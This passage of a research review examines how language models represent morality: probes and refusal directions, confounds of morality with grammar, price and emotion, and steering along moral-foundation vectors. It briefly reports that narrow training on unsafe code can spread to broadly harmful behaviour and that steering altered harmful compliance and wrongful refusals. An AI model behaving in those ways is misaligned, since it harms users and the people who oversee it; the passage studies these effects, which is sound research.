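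Refusal directions vary by category too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputes each category's direction from repeated samples of 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered benign ones. Two directions for the same category typically had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and directions for different categories were systematically less similar. The differences between categories are therefore larger than sampling error would produce, but they concern when a model refuses rather than what kind of wrong it detects.

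Park and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions need not stay independent. When they added a category's remainder at one layer, activations at later layers usually moved towards general harm, and moved further than when they added random perpendicular directions. A model could therefore represent cheating and injury separately in its middle layers and still combine them into one judgment of harm later. The angle between care and fairness at layer 7 does not rule this out.

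### Justice and welfare in the ETHICS benchmark

ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, has separate sections for justice and for utilitarianism, which concerns people's welfare. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on these sections and three others: deontology (moral rules), virtue and commonsense morality. They used six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and tested each probe on the sections it was not trained on. They reasoned that if the models had a single good–bad axis, the probes should transfer about equally well to every section.

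About two-thirds of the way through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue, and a commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice. Guessing gives about 0.5. Xu and colleagues describe the utilitarian probe as transferring moderately well and the justice probe as highly specialized. They conclude that the models do not reduce ethics to one axis.

The question format weakens this conclusion for justice and welfare in particular. Each utilitarian prompt contains one pleasant and one unpleasant scenario, in random order, and asks which is preferable, so the correct answer depends only on the order. A model with a single good–bad axis could give both orders the same overall score, and the probe would then have to learn the order instead. Each justice prompt describes one scenario and asks whether it is just. A probe trained on either kind of prompt could therefore fail on the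 other even if the model represented unfairness and lost welfare identically.

Commonsense and justice prompts are more alike, since both ask for a verdict on one scenario, so the score of 0.51 is harder to dismiss. But the probe's direction may still separate just from unjust scenarios, even if its threshold is in the wrong place. Xu and colleagues found that probes remained highly confident when they failed. A badly placed threshold would produce this pattern, because nearly every scenario would fall far to one side of it and about half the answers would be wrong. Testing whether the probe ranks just scenarios above unjust ones would avoid this problem, since the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold.

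Xu and colleagues also report two checks they ran after submitting the paper. In one, rewording a scenario without changing its meaning often changed the probe's prediction. In the other, steering along the probe directions changed whether models preferred option A or B but didn't make their answers more ethical. Both results suggest that the probes partly measure how each section of the benchmark phrases its questions.

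### Crossing harm with fairness

Most everyday wrongs mix harm with unfairness. A scammer takes unfair advantage of someone and leaves them poorer, and a bully usually hurts someone weaker. To separate the two, researchers need acts that are unfair but harmless and acts that are harmful but fair, preferably in the same setting.

Suppose a babysitter makes cocoa for twins. In the unfair but harmless version, the cocoa is pleasantly warm, but he slips his favourite an extra marshmallow and the other twin never notices. In the harmful but fair version, he gives each twin one marshmallow but deliberately serves the cocoa scalding, and both burn their mouths. A third version has warm cocoa and equal marshmallows, and a fourth has scalding cocoa and an extra marshmallow for the favourite.

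Fairness here means equality. If it meant proportionality, or people getting what they deserve, it would be hard to find harmful acts that were wrong but fair, because an undeserved burn, for example, would also be unfair.

Let **x**₀ be the average activation for versions with neither wrong, **x**ᵤ for those that are only unfair, **x**ₕ for those that are only harmful, and **x**ᵤₕ for those that are both. The effects of harm and unfairness are

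harm = (**x**ₕ + **x**ᵤₕ − **x**₀ − **x**ᵤ) / 2,

unfairness = (**x**ᵤ + **x**ᵤₕ − **x**₀ − **x**ₕ) / 2.

This avoids the artifact of a shared contrast set. If the four averages are perpendicular and equally long, the positive contributions of **x**₀ and **x**ᵤₕ to the dot product of the two effects cancel the negative contributions of **x**ᵤ and **x**ₕ, so the cosine is 0. Subtracting **x**₀ from both **x**ᵤ and **x**ₕ would instead give a cosine of 0.5.

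Researchers could also project the two single wrongs onto care and fairness directions computed from other sentences. The table shows the scores that four hypotheses predict, relative to warm cocoa and equal marshmallows. In the table, the two wrongs are equally bad and each produces a shift of length 1. A real study would have to approximate this by choosing acts that people rate as equally wrong.

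| Hypothesis | Unfair, harmless act: care score | Unfair, harmless act: fairness score | Harmful, fair act: care score | Harmful, fair act: fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis of badness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two unrelated directions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two directions that share badness | 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Unfairness is harm plus a further part | 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.26 |

The cosine between the care and fairness directions is 0.26 in both of the last two rows, so the crossed design is needed to distinguish these hypotheses. If the directions share badness, the extra marshmallow should raise the care score although it hurts nobody. If they share harm, the marshmallow should leave the care score unchanged, while the scalding cocoa should raise the fairness score.

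Schein and Gray would doubt that people see the favouritism as harmless, since they raise the same objection to stories about harmless wrongs. People would therefore have to rate how harmful they find the act in each sentence. Schein and Gray's theory predicts that, across many scenes that vary in perceived harm, care scores for unfair acts will follow these ratings and fall to zero where people perceive no harm.

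None of the studies of moral foundations or harm categories used this design. The closest material is a set of 20 dilemmas that Reblitz-Richardson generated to set care against fairness, each paired with a neutral counterpart. Every dilemma involves both concerns, so a direction computed from them cannot show what each concern contributes. Rewriting each dilemma twice, once to remove the harm and once to remove the unfairness, would supply the missing versions that involve only one concern.

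## Whether moral goodness shares an axis with other kinds of good

The six foundation directions in OLMo-2 1B have a mean cosine of 0.26, so they partly overlap, but we can't tell from the angles what they have in common. The shared component might represent morality, a broader judgment that something is good or bad, or the emotion that comes with most stories about wrongdoing. A good deed, a good sentence and a good watch are good in different ways. If a language model represented all three kinds of goodness on one axis, a "moral" direction in its activations might only measure general approval.

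Sentences with only some of these properties can distinguish between the possibilities. The table shows how three kinds of sentence should score, relative to a neutral sentence, on an axis where cruel acts score high.

| What the axis represents | A generous act | A greeting full of grammatical errors | A pet dying peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral relevance | High | Neutral | Neutral |
| Moral badness | Low | Neutral | Neutral |
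| Badness of any kind | Low | High | High |
| Unpleasant emotion | Low | Neutral | High |
| Emotional intensity | High | Neutral | High |

Cho and colleagues tested several of these possibilities by crossing morality with grammar, with price and later with pleasantness.

### Ratings of morality, grammar and price

They started from 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences whose morality and grammar vary independently. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four prices. In the kidney sentence, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a $39,500 Patek Philippe.

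Native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to 10, with one group judging morality and another judging grammar. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.05. Nobody rated the value of the objects, so Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices, which also correlated with morality at 0.05. Their price results therefore show that models make mistakes, but not that people would avoid them.

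Many models did not separate morality from grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality ratings correlated with grammar ratings at 0.46 and with price ratings at 0.73. The model gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77, while people gave it 8.22. A sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water projects contains a grammatical error, and people rated it 4.95, but the model rated it 9.29.

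The table gives correlations for some of the models. The first column uses people's morality ratings instead of the model's own, so the figure for Qwen2.5 7B differs slightly from 0.46.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
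| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The last five are closed models, which companies offer only as a service. The recent ones do not confuse grammar with morality, as Cho and colleagues write of closed models in general, but the old GPT-3.5 shows the strongest grammatical effect in the table. Morality still influences the price ratings of two small closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but not those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some open-weight models also avoid both mistakes. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, has correlations of 0.09 and 0.05.

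The confusion runs in only one direction, since neither grammatical errors nor prices affected the models' ratings of morality. For all nine models in the table, those ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's ratings. A single axis for every kind of goodness would predict mistakes in both directions, so that a badly written sentence about donating a kidney would also seem less virtuous.

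Some of the confusion depends on how researchers ask the question. The price prompt told models to "rate the sentence" by the value of the object in it, which encourages them to judge the whole scene. When Cho and colleagues added a definition of economic value that excluded moral and emotional connotations, the correlation between price and morality ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.01 in OLMo 3.1 32B and from 0.57 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5 72B, but only to 0.59 in Qwen2.5 7B. Asking models to reason step by step removed the significant grammatical effect from all 11 models that had shown it, but morality still influenced price ratings in four models. Most of these models can evidently distinguish the properties when the task requires it.

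Another possible explanation for the correlation between morality and grammar ratings is rarity, since models might give lower ratings to any improbable text, whether it describes a crime or contains an error. Cho and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 7B by controlling for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. With this control, the correlation was 0.49, so rarity does not explain it.

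### Scores along the three directions

To look for the same pattern in activations, Cho and colleagues computed a grammar direction and a price direction in addition to their moral one. The grammar direction is the average activation for correct sentences minus the average for incorrect ones. The price direction contrasts expensive objects, such as a Fabergé egg, with cheap ones, such as a plastic Easter egg. They then scored the 68 sentences in each set along the moral direction and along the grammar or price direction, whichever matched the set.

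In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammar scores correlate most strongly at layer 21, with a correlation of 0.75. Moral content accounts for about three times as much of the variation in the grammar scores as grammatical errors do, but grammar has no detectable effect on the moral scores.

Cho and colleagues conclude from such correlations that the directions lie very close together. But the correlation between two sets of scores depends on how widely the sentences spread along each direction, as well as on the angle between them. Suppose the moral direction **u** and the grammar direction **v** have a cosine of only 0.2, and a sentence's activation is M**u** + G**v**, where M is its moral quality and G its grammatical quality. The scores are then

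moral score = M + 0.2G,

grammar score = 0.2M + G.

If moral quality and grammatical quality are independent and moral quality varies five times as widely, the moral and grammar scores correlate at 0.73, although their directions are 78 degrees apart. The grammar score correlates at 0.71 with both qualities, while the moral score correlates almost perfectly with moral quality and at only 0.04 with grammatical quality. A modest overlap between the directions, smaller than the average overlap between moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, can therefore produce both the high correlation and the asymmetry.

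The factor of five is invented, but the sentences plausibly vary more in morality than in grammar. The acts range from saving a life to mass murder, while a grammatical error may be only a wrong verb ending. Researchers could test this explanation by using milder acts and worse grammar. If it is right, moral scores should then depend more on grammar, and grammar scores less on morality.

In Gemma-2 9B, the grammar direction barely measured grammar in these sentences. At layer 10, where its scores correlated most strongly with moral scores, moral content affected the grammar scores but the number of grammatical errors had no detectable effect. The correlation therefore can't show that moral and grammatical goodness share an axis in that model.

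The price results are harder still to reconcile with a single axis of goodness. In early layers, moral and price scores correlate positively, at up to 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral-Small 24B. In middle layers the correlations are negative, reaching −0.80, −0.47 and −0.56 respectively. Sentences about good deeds get lower price scores in these middle layers, even though Qwen2.5 7B gives the objects in them higher price ratings. If good deeds and valuable objects were at the same end of a common axis, the correlation would be positive at every layer.

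The negative values may partly reflect differences other than price between the expensive and cheap objects, such as superyachts and inflatable pool floats. Cho and colleagues recomputed the price direction without brand names, so that "Banksy painting" became "famous painting". At layer 36 of Gemma-2 9B, this raised the correlation between moral and price scores from 0.15 to 0.95, and the old and new price directions had a cosine of only 0.18. They take this as confirmation that brand names do not cause the effect. But it also means that the measured relationship depends heavily on which objects define the price direction.

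Base models show correlations too, so pretraining is enough to produce them, but instruction tuning can change them greatly. In Mistral-Small 24B, the moral–grammatical correlations in the base and tuned versions differ by 1.07 at layer 21, and the moral–economic correlations differ by 1.31 at layer 18. A difference larger than 1 means that the correlation is positive in one version and negative in the other.

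### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues next changed the activations while the models were rating sentences. At one layer at a time, they replaced every activation **h** with

**h** − α(**v** · **h**)**v**,

where **v** is the moral direction. Setting α to 1 removes the part of the activation along **v**, and setting it to 2 reverses that part. Removal did not reliably affect moral ratings, so they used reversal. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings of animal sizes and other non-moral quantities did not change.

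Reversing the moral direction made price ratings more accurate. In Qwen2.5 7B, their correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer. Reversing the direction in the middle layers also improved grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't use one axis for all kinds of value. If it used its moral direction to represent price, reversing that direction would have made expensive objects seem cheap. The model must have other information about price, and moral information evidently interferes with the use of that information.

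The success of reversal also suggests that moral goodness affects the ratings through more than one direction. Suppose a price rating equals P + λM, where P is the true price, M is moral goodness, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. The rating's correlation with price is 1/√(1 + λ²). Removing M would make the correlation perfect, but reversing it would only change λ to −λ and leave the correlation unchanged. Reversal helps if moral goodness also affects the rating through other directions. If half of the influence comes through the moral direction and half through others, reversal makes the halves cancel, while removal leaves one half. Cho and colleagues likewise suggest that models may represent morality redundantly, which could explain why removal was ineffective.

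Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behavior, such as writing unsafe code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated ways. Several studies that Cho and colleagues cite trace this spread to directions that the harmful behaviors share. Cho and colleagues conjecture that such training works by shifting or flipping a general value axis, but they have not yet tested this.

### Pleasant and unpleasant scenes

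Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, so the effects on grammar and price ratings might come from emotion. Emotion and morality are almost impossible to separate in the original sentences, where Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of pleasantness and morality correlated at 1.00.

Cho and colleagues therefore wrote 17 scenes that are pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. They again included grammatical errors and objects with prices, and tested the models that had failed to distinguish grammar or price from morality.

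For grammar, pleasantness had a weaker effect than morality in all 11 models, with an average correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.37, and its effect was statistically significant only in Gemma 3 4B. For price, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of 19 models, and in three of those its effect was stronger than morality's. One of the three was Qwen2.5 7B, the main example of moral interference. Its price ratings correlated at 0.85 with pleasantness and 0.73 with morality, so the influence on them is at least partly emotional or broadly evaluative.

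The difference for grammar may arise partly because some scenes are more upsetting than others. A dead rat is much less disturbing than a massacre. Even if emotion alone lowered grammar ratings, milder scenes would produce smaller correlations. A fair comparison needs scenes of natural disaster or bereavement that people find as upsetting as the crimes.

A second test mixed pleasantness and morality within each sentence. In one version, a market trader who has sold almost nothing runs after an old man to return an overpayment. In another, a trader who has sold out by noon keeps the money. This mixing lowered the correlation between pleasantness and morality to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality ratings still correlated with grammar ratings at 0.38 and with price ratings at 0.45. After controlling for pleasantness, these correlations were 0.30 and 0.46.

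Cho and colleagues conclude that the interference reflects moral value specifically. The mixed sentences do support a moral contribution beyond pleasantness, but this test covered only one model, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the pleasantness ratings. Any errors in those ratings would leave some of the emotional effect in the effect they attribute to morality.

OLMo 3.1 32B is especially relevant because it belongs to the same family as the models whose foundation directions share a component. Pleasantness had almost no effect on its ratings of grammar (0.04) or price (0.06), while morality had large effects on both (0.41 and 0.89). This suggests that the model treats moral content as more than just pleasant or unpleasant. But OLMo 3.1 32B is much larger and newer than OLMo-2 1B, and its ratings do not show what the shared component in the smaller model represents.

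### An emotional axis from nine stories

Many language models have an easily found direction for emotion, which may be separate from other directions. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine very short stories for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and a neutral state, and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged the last-token activations for each state at the next-to-last layer, then took the first principal component of the nine averages and oriented it so that joy lies at the positive end. The result is an axis of valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something is.

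In Qwen3-4B, this axis separates positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832, although the researchers used no labelled reviews to find it. They extracted it from 14 models and compared its scores for descriptions of 28 video clips with viewers' ratings of the clips. The correlations exceeded 0.85 in seven models, Mistral-7B and all six sizes of Qwen3. In four others, including Llama 4 Scout and Phi-2, they were between 0.65 and 0.83. The method failed in three older, small models, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.28.

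The Qwen3-4B axis also matches human brain activity to some extent. Radwan and colleagues fitted a linear model to electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from 123 people who watched the 28 clips. The linear model's predictions of where each clip fell on the axis had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual positions. Much of the signal came from clips with strong emotional contrasts. At the electrode with the strongest signal, the correlation was 0.87 for the nine clips that showed anger, amusement or tenderness and about zero for the other 19.

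A moral direction might overlap with the valence axis, but removing that axis would be a poor way to measure how much of morality is emotional. Radwan and colleagues trained a probe to classify film reviews using the full activations of Qwen3-4B and got an AUC of 0.909. When they removed the valence axis and trained a new probe, the AUC fell only to 0.907. This drop was small but larger than the drop from removing random directions, so the axis does carry information about sentiment, but nearly all of that information is also available elsewhere in the activations. Foundation directions could therefore still share an emotional component after a researcher removed this axis.

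The stories also contain some moral content. In the anger story, a driver cuts someone off in traffic and laughs, and in the tenderness story, a grandparent takes care not to wake a sleeping child. If this axis overlaps with a moral direction, the overlap could come from emotional content in the moral sentences or moral content in the emotional stories.

Radwan and colleagues used the same method to find axes for 20 other concepts, including fear, envy, shame, sarcasm and urgency. The axes separated the two poles of their own concepts with an average AUC of 0.97, and those of the other concepts with an average AUC of 0.83. They emphasize this gap as evidence that the axes are specific. But the second figure is still high, even considering that they could orient each axis whichever way worked better. Axes found from a few stories seem to have much in common, and one possible explanation is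 a general contrast between good and bad. The method did badly on toxicity, a concept close to morality, with an AUC of only 0.59 on real comments.

### The missing emotional control

Two of the six non-moral concepts in Reblitz-Richardson's control experiment, sentiment and grammaticality, have a good end and a bad end. If a model placed all kinds of goodness on one axis, its directions for these two concepts should be similar. The mean cosine across all 15 pairs of non-moral concepts was only 0.013, but this pair could still have a cosine of about 0.2 if the others averaged zero. The mean also doesn't measure how close the sentiment direction is to the moral ones, because it includes only non-moral concepts.

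Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment that could separate morality from emotional charge, but he did not run it. It would use the same kind of probe as for the foundations, on emotional sentences with no moral content, each paired with a matched neutral sentence. One pair might be "Her dog died in its sleep", which is sad but involves no wrongdoing, and "Her dog lay in its basket".

The closest equivalent to the six moral foundations would be six groups of emotional sentences without moral content, for instance about bereavement, illness, storms, rotten food, reunions and good news. A researcher would compute a direction for each group, then compare the six emotional directions with one another and with the six moral directions. If emotion explains the shared moral component, the cosines between emotional and moral directions should be about 0.26, as they are among the moral directions.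 If the shared component is specifically moral, these cosines should be close to zero, even if the emotional directions resemble one another.

Both pleasant and unpleasant groups are needed because the foundation directions contrast moral sentences with neutral ones, so they could share emotional intensity, which can be as high in a moving reunion as in a bereavement. If only the unpleasant groups aligned with the moral directions, the shared component would be closer to unpleasantness. Cho and colleagues' morally neutral scenes would be a good starting point, though each would need to be paired with an emotionally neutral scene.

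The word-based sentiment scores that Yu and colleagues computed for their vignettes make it unlikely that the five foundation directions have only negative wording in common. But averages near zero can also result from strong emotions that cancel out, and the scores don't cover the OLMo models' directions, which come from different sentences. Human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each vignette feels would be more informative, because researchers could then compare moral and conventional violations that are equally upsetting.

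The scores raise a possible problem with the finding that loyalty and authority nearly merge. The two sets of vignettes differ in tone by 0.40, so a direction that contrasts them probably measures tone as well as the kind of wrong. If Reddit posts about loyalty and authority are similar in tone, the tone part of the direction would not help separate them, and the two foundations could look closer than they are. Matching the vignettes for tone before computing the direction would show whether this matters.

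## Whether steering one foundation moves the others

The angles between directions don't show whether a model uses those directions. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it runs, and then measuring how its answers change. Steering along any one foundation's direction should shift judgments about all the foundations if the model has only one moral axis. If the foundations have unrelated directions, steering towards care should change judgments about care but not about loyalty.

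### The pattern to look for

At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where **v** is the foundation's direction and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The score along another foundation's direction **u** immediately changes by α(**u** · **v**), so the angles fix the effect at that layer. With the mean cosine of 0.26 from OLMo-2 1B, a push of 1 along care raises the fairness score by 0.26. Only an experiment can show what happens in later layers and in the model's answers, where the overlap might grow or disappear.

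A complete experiment steers along every direction in turn and measures every foundation each time. If the answers simply followed the angles, three of the foundations would give these results:

| Direction added | Effect on care | Effect on fairness | Effect on loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Random direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

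A single moral axis would make every entry in the first three rows 1, while unrelated directions would make the entries of 0.26 equal to 0.

One way to summarize such a table is to subtract the average off-target effect from the average on-target effect. This measure of selectivity is 0.74 here. It would be 0 for a single axis and 1 for unrelated directions. Some directions may push harder than others, and some questions may be easier to shift, but in a complete table these differences add equally to both averages and cancel. If the table is incomplete, they may not cancel.

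### Steering from vice to virtue

Hu and colleagues steered a Llama-3.1 model with the virtue-minus-vice vectors they had computed at layer 17. They did not scale these vectors to length 1, so adding one copy of a vector moves an activation by the distance from the average activation for vicious sentences to the average for virtuous ones. To measure the effect inside the model, they added two copies and applied their probe, which has ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation, and is right about two-thirds of the time.

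The probe's errors could provide evidence for a common valence axis. If they fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, 44% would have the right polarity but the wrong foundation, such as an act of kindness classified as loyalty. A much higher share would suggest that the model represents good and bad more clearly than it represents the foundations. Hu and colleagues report only that the probe tended to confuse authority with loyalty and was most confident about sanctity. They do not break the errors down by polarity, so the reported errors do not support either view. A more direct test would be to train a probe to tell virtue from vice in four foundations and then try it on the fifth.

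Hu and colleagues also trained separate probes on English and Chinese sentences and tested each on the other language. The sanctity-vice probes transferred well in both directions, while those for fairness-vice, loyalty-virtue and authority-vice transferred poorly. For care, the Chinese probes did about 28 percentage points better on English than the English probes did on Chinese. They attribute this gap to the breadth of the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, but a badly placed threshold could also produce such a gap. The word lists behind the sentences also differ. The Chinese list counts refusing bribes as loyalty, whereas an English list would probably count it as fairness. The vector for a foundation therefore depends partly on how the word list defines that foundation.

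In the steering test, each vector mainly affected its own foundation. The care vector raised the probe's reading for care-virtue by 0.113 and lowered its reading for care-vice by 0.118. The sanctity vector raised the sanctity-virtue reading by 0.313 and lowered the sanctity-vice reading by 0.188. But the fairness and loyalty vectors each also raised the authority-virtue reading, and all five vectors lowered the sanctity-vice reading.

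The first spillover agrees with other evidence that fairness and loyalty lie close to authority. A common valence axis would produce the second, but it should also lower the other vices. Hu and colleagues suggest that every virtue requires distance from degradation. The words used for sanctity-vice, such as "filth" and "obscene", are also among the most unpleasant in the dictionary, so the vectors may share a component of pleasantness. Alternatively, any large disturbance might move activations out of the region that the probe classifies as sanctity-vice. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this last explanation.

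The probe detects spillover poorly. It converts its scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so if the reported shifts are changes in probability, the five virtues cannot all rise much together. If Hu and colleagues also read the probe at the layer where they added the vector, adding λ**V** changes the raw score for a class with weights **w** by λ(**w** · **V**), regardless of the sentence or what later layers do with the vector. The result would then be another measurement of the angles between the steering vector and the probe's weights.

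### The effect on what the model writes

Hu and colleagues next had the steered model continue short openings, and GPT-5 classified each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the percentage of virtuous continuations.

| Foundation | Two copies subtracted | No steering | Two copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20 | 65 | 92 |
| Fairness | 14 | 36 | 76 |
| Loyalty | 17 | 58 | 61 |
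| Authority | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Sanctity | 17 | 65 | 90 |

The paper states that virtuous responses exceeded 85% across the foundations, but its figures for fairness and loyalty are lower. Virtuous responses for loyalty peaked at 69% with one copy of the steering vector added, then fell as more were added. Steering towards vice worked for all five foundations.

These results show that the vectors affect behavior, but not that each vector affects only its own foundation. Each vector's results are for openings about its own foundation, and the judge rated how good or bad the continuations were. A single vector for general goodness could produce the same results. Testing the care vector on openings about loyalty would begin to show whether steering one foundation moves the others.

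Some of the examples also look more emotional than moral. After the opening "When I visited the historic temple," the model steered towards vice described disgust at the stench and the model steered towards virtue admired the serene atmosphere, but neither visitor does anything right or wrong. After an opening about a group project, steering away from fairness produced anger at a partner who had not done his share, which is a complaint about unfairness rather than an unfair act.

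To check what the vectors represent, Hu and colleagues also injected each one into the model and asked it to name the moral concept. The model answered "justice" for both fairness and authority. For care, it named respect for all living beings; for loyalty, respect for autonomy; and for sanctity, doing good and avoiding harm. Hu and colleagues take these answers as confirmation that the vectors match their foundations, but only the answers for fairness and care are clear matches. Justice, autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm are the four standard principles of medical ethics, and the prompt asked for an ethical principle, so the model may have been repeating a familiar list.

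### An averaged virtue vector

If the vectors share a component, their average should work about as well as any one of them. Suppose each vector is **V**ₖ = **g** + **t**ₖ, where **g** is common to all five and **t**ₖ is specific to one foundation. The average keeps all of **g** but only a fifth of each **t**ₖ.

Hu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with such an average and tested it on two safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless requests that a model may wrongly refuse, such as where to have a sick dog put down. The average vector and the single vectors gave comparable, limited improvements on both.

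We would expect this result if the component shared by the foundations produced most of the steering effect. But the benchmarks measure refusal and compliance, not care or loyalty, so they could hardly reveal a difference between foundations. The result therefore shows only that the parts specific to each foundation were not needed for this task, not that they do not exist. Without a random vector for comparison, it also does not show that the shared component is moral.

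A third method did better. For each sentence, it added each of the five vectors in proportion to the probe's probability for the corresponding vice, ignoring probabilities below 0.2. The success rate of harmful requests fell to 19.66%, and the rate of wrongful refusals fell to 2.00%. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the method's ability to handle conflicts between foundations, but unlike the others, this method also steers only when the probe detects a vice. Applying the averaged vector only in those cases would show how much of the improvement comes from when the method steers rather than which foundations it chooses.

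### Near-linear responses in 14 models

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest steering experiment, using their five foundation directions in all 14 models. To make steering strengths comparable across models, they expressed each as a fraction ρ of the average activation length at each layer, measured on 10,000 web documents, and tested seven values of ρ from −0.2 to 0.2. Steering at these strengths did little general damage, lowering accuracy on a test of academic knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

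The steered models answered the questionnaire that Atari and colleagues developed. Yu and colleagues scored each answer by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely one. They fitted a straight line to the change in score for the foundation they were steering. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the line sloped upwards and accounted for at least 90% of the variation. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B.

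After steering along each foundation, the researchers scored only the matching scale. For example, when they steered along care, they measured care but do not report any effect on fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

If each direction is tested only on its own foundation's score, we can't tell from the results whether there is one axis or several. All five directions may largely represent moral relevance. Adding any of them could then make the model treat every moral concern as more important, which would raise the matching score each time. The matching scores would also rise if the directions simply made the model prefer higher numbers.

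Even the count of 68 is less impressive than it looks. For a small push, the change in a score S is approximately

S(**h** + α**v**) − S(**h**) ≈ α(**v** · ∇S),

where ∇S, the gradient, lists how quickly the score changes with each number in the activation. The right-hand side is a straight line in α for any direction **v**, including a random one. A random direction's line slopes upwards half the time, and Yu and colleagues needed only one suitable layer for each combination. A fresh random direction at each of ten layers would give at least one upward slope 99.9% of the time. Larger pushes and rounding errors can spoil the straight line, so random directions would not pass at every layer, but many might pass at one.

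The size of the response is more informative, and it varied widely. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the slope was 2.62, so the strongest push raised the score by about half a point on a five-point scale. In the base version, the slope was 0.13, a rise of less than 0.03 points. Responses also differed between foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushes of the same absolute size moved care almost six times as much as authority. Steering through sparse features produced larger slopes in most cases, but it too was scored only on the matching scale.

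### From care and authority to other values

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether values can move in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues computed a direction from authority vignettes to care vignettes and chose the layer where steering along it most increased the care score relative to the authority score. They then gave the steered models a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Steering towards care should raise universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence, and lower tradition and conformity.

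For the four individual values, 43 of the 56 changes (77%) had the predicted sign. The share is almost the same, at 76%, when two broader scores that combine related values are included, but those scores are not independent evidence. All the changes had the predicted sign in eight models, and none did in the base version of Mistral-7B.

This result is hard to explain with a single axis of moral relevance or goodness, because tradition and benevolence are both values and should rise together. But the scoring subtracts each model's average rating across all the values, which removes any general preference for high numbers and any general rise in moral concern. The experiment is therefore some evidence for a second dimension in most of the models, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect is shared across values.

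The results for politics were worse. In people, valuing care correlates with being liberal, so steering towards care should have made the models describe themselves as more liberal. Only four of the 14 did so, while four barely changed and six became slightly more conservative. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single question and to the training that discourages chatbots from stating political views. That training cannot explain the results for four of the six models that became more conservative, because they are base models and have not had it. The answers to the political question itself therefore do not support their claim that steering recovers the link between the binding foundations and conservatism.

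### An experiment that measured all five scores

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report the off-target effects that Yu and colleagues leave out. They use an older questionnaire that scores each of five foundations from 6 to 36. For each vector, they took a single pair of contrasting Norwegian sentences, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens at layer 15, and calculated the difference. They then steered the model by adding five times that difference. One pair contrasted loyalty with betrayal, and two others represented the individualizing and binding groups of foundations.

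Google's Gemma 4 E4B was the only model that still distinguished the foundations to some extent under steering. Its scores changed as follows:

| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards loyalty | −7.7 | −7.8 | +5.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Towards betrayal | −4.8 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Towards the individualizing group | −6.1 | −1.8 | +6.5 | +8.4 | +6.9 |
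| Towards the binding group | −17.6 | −11.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

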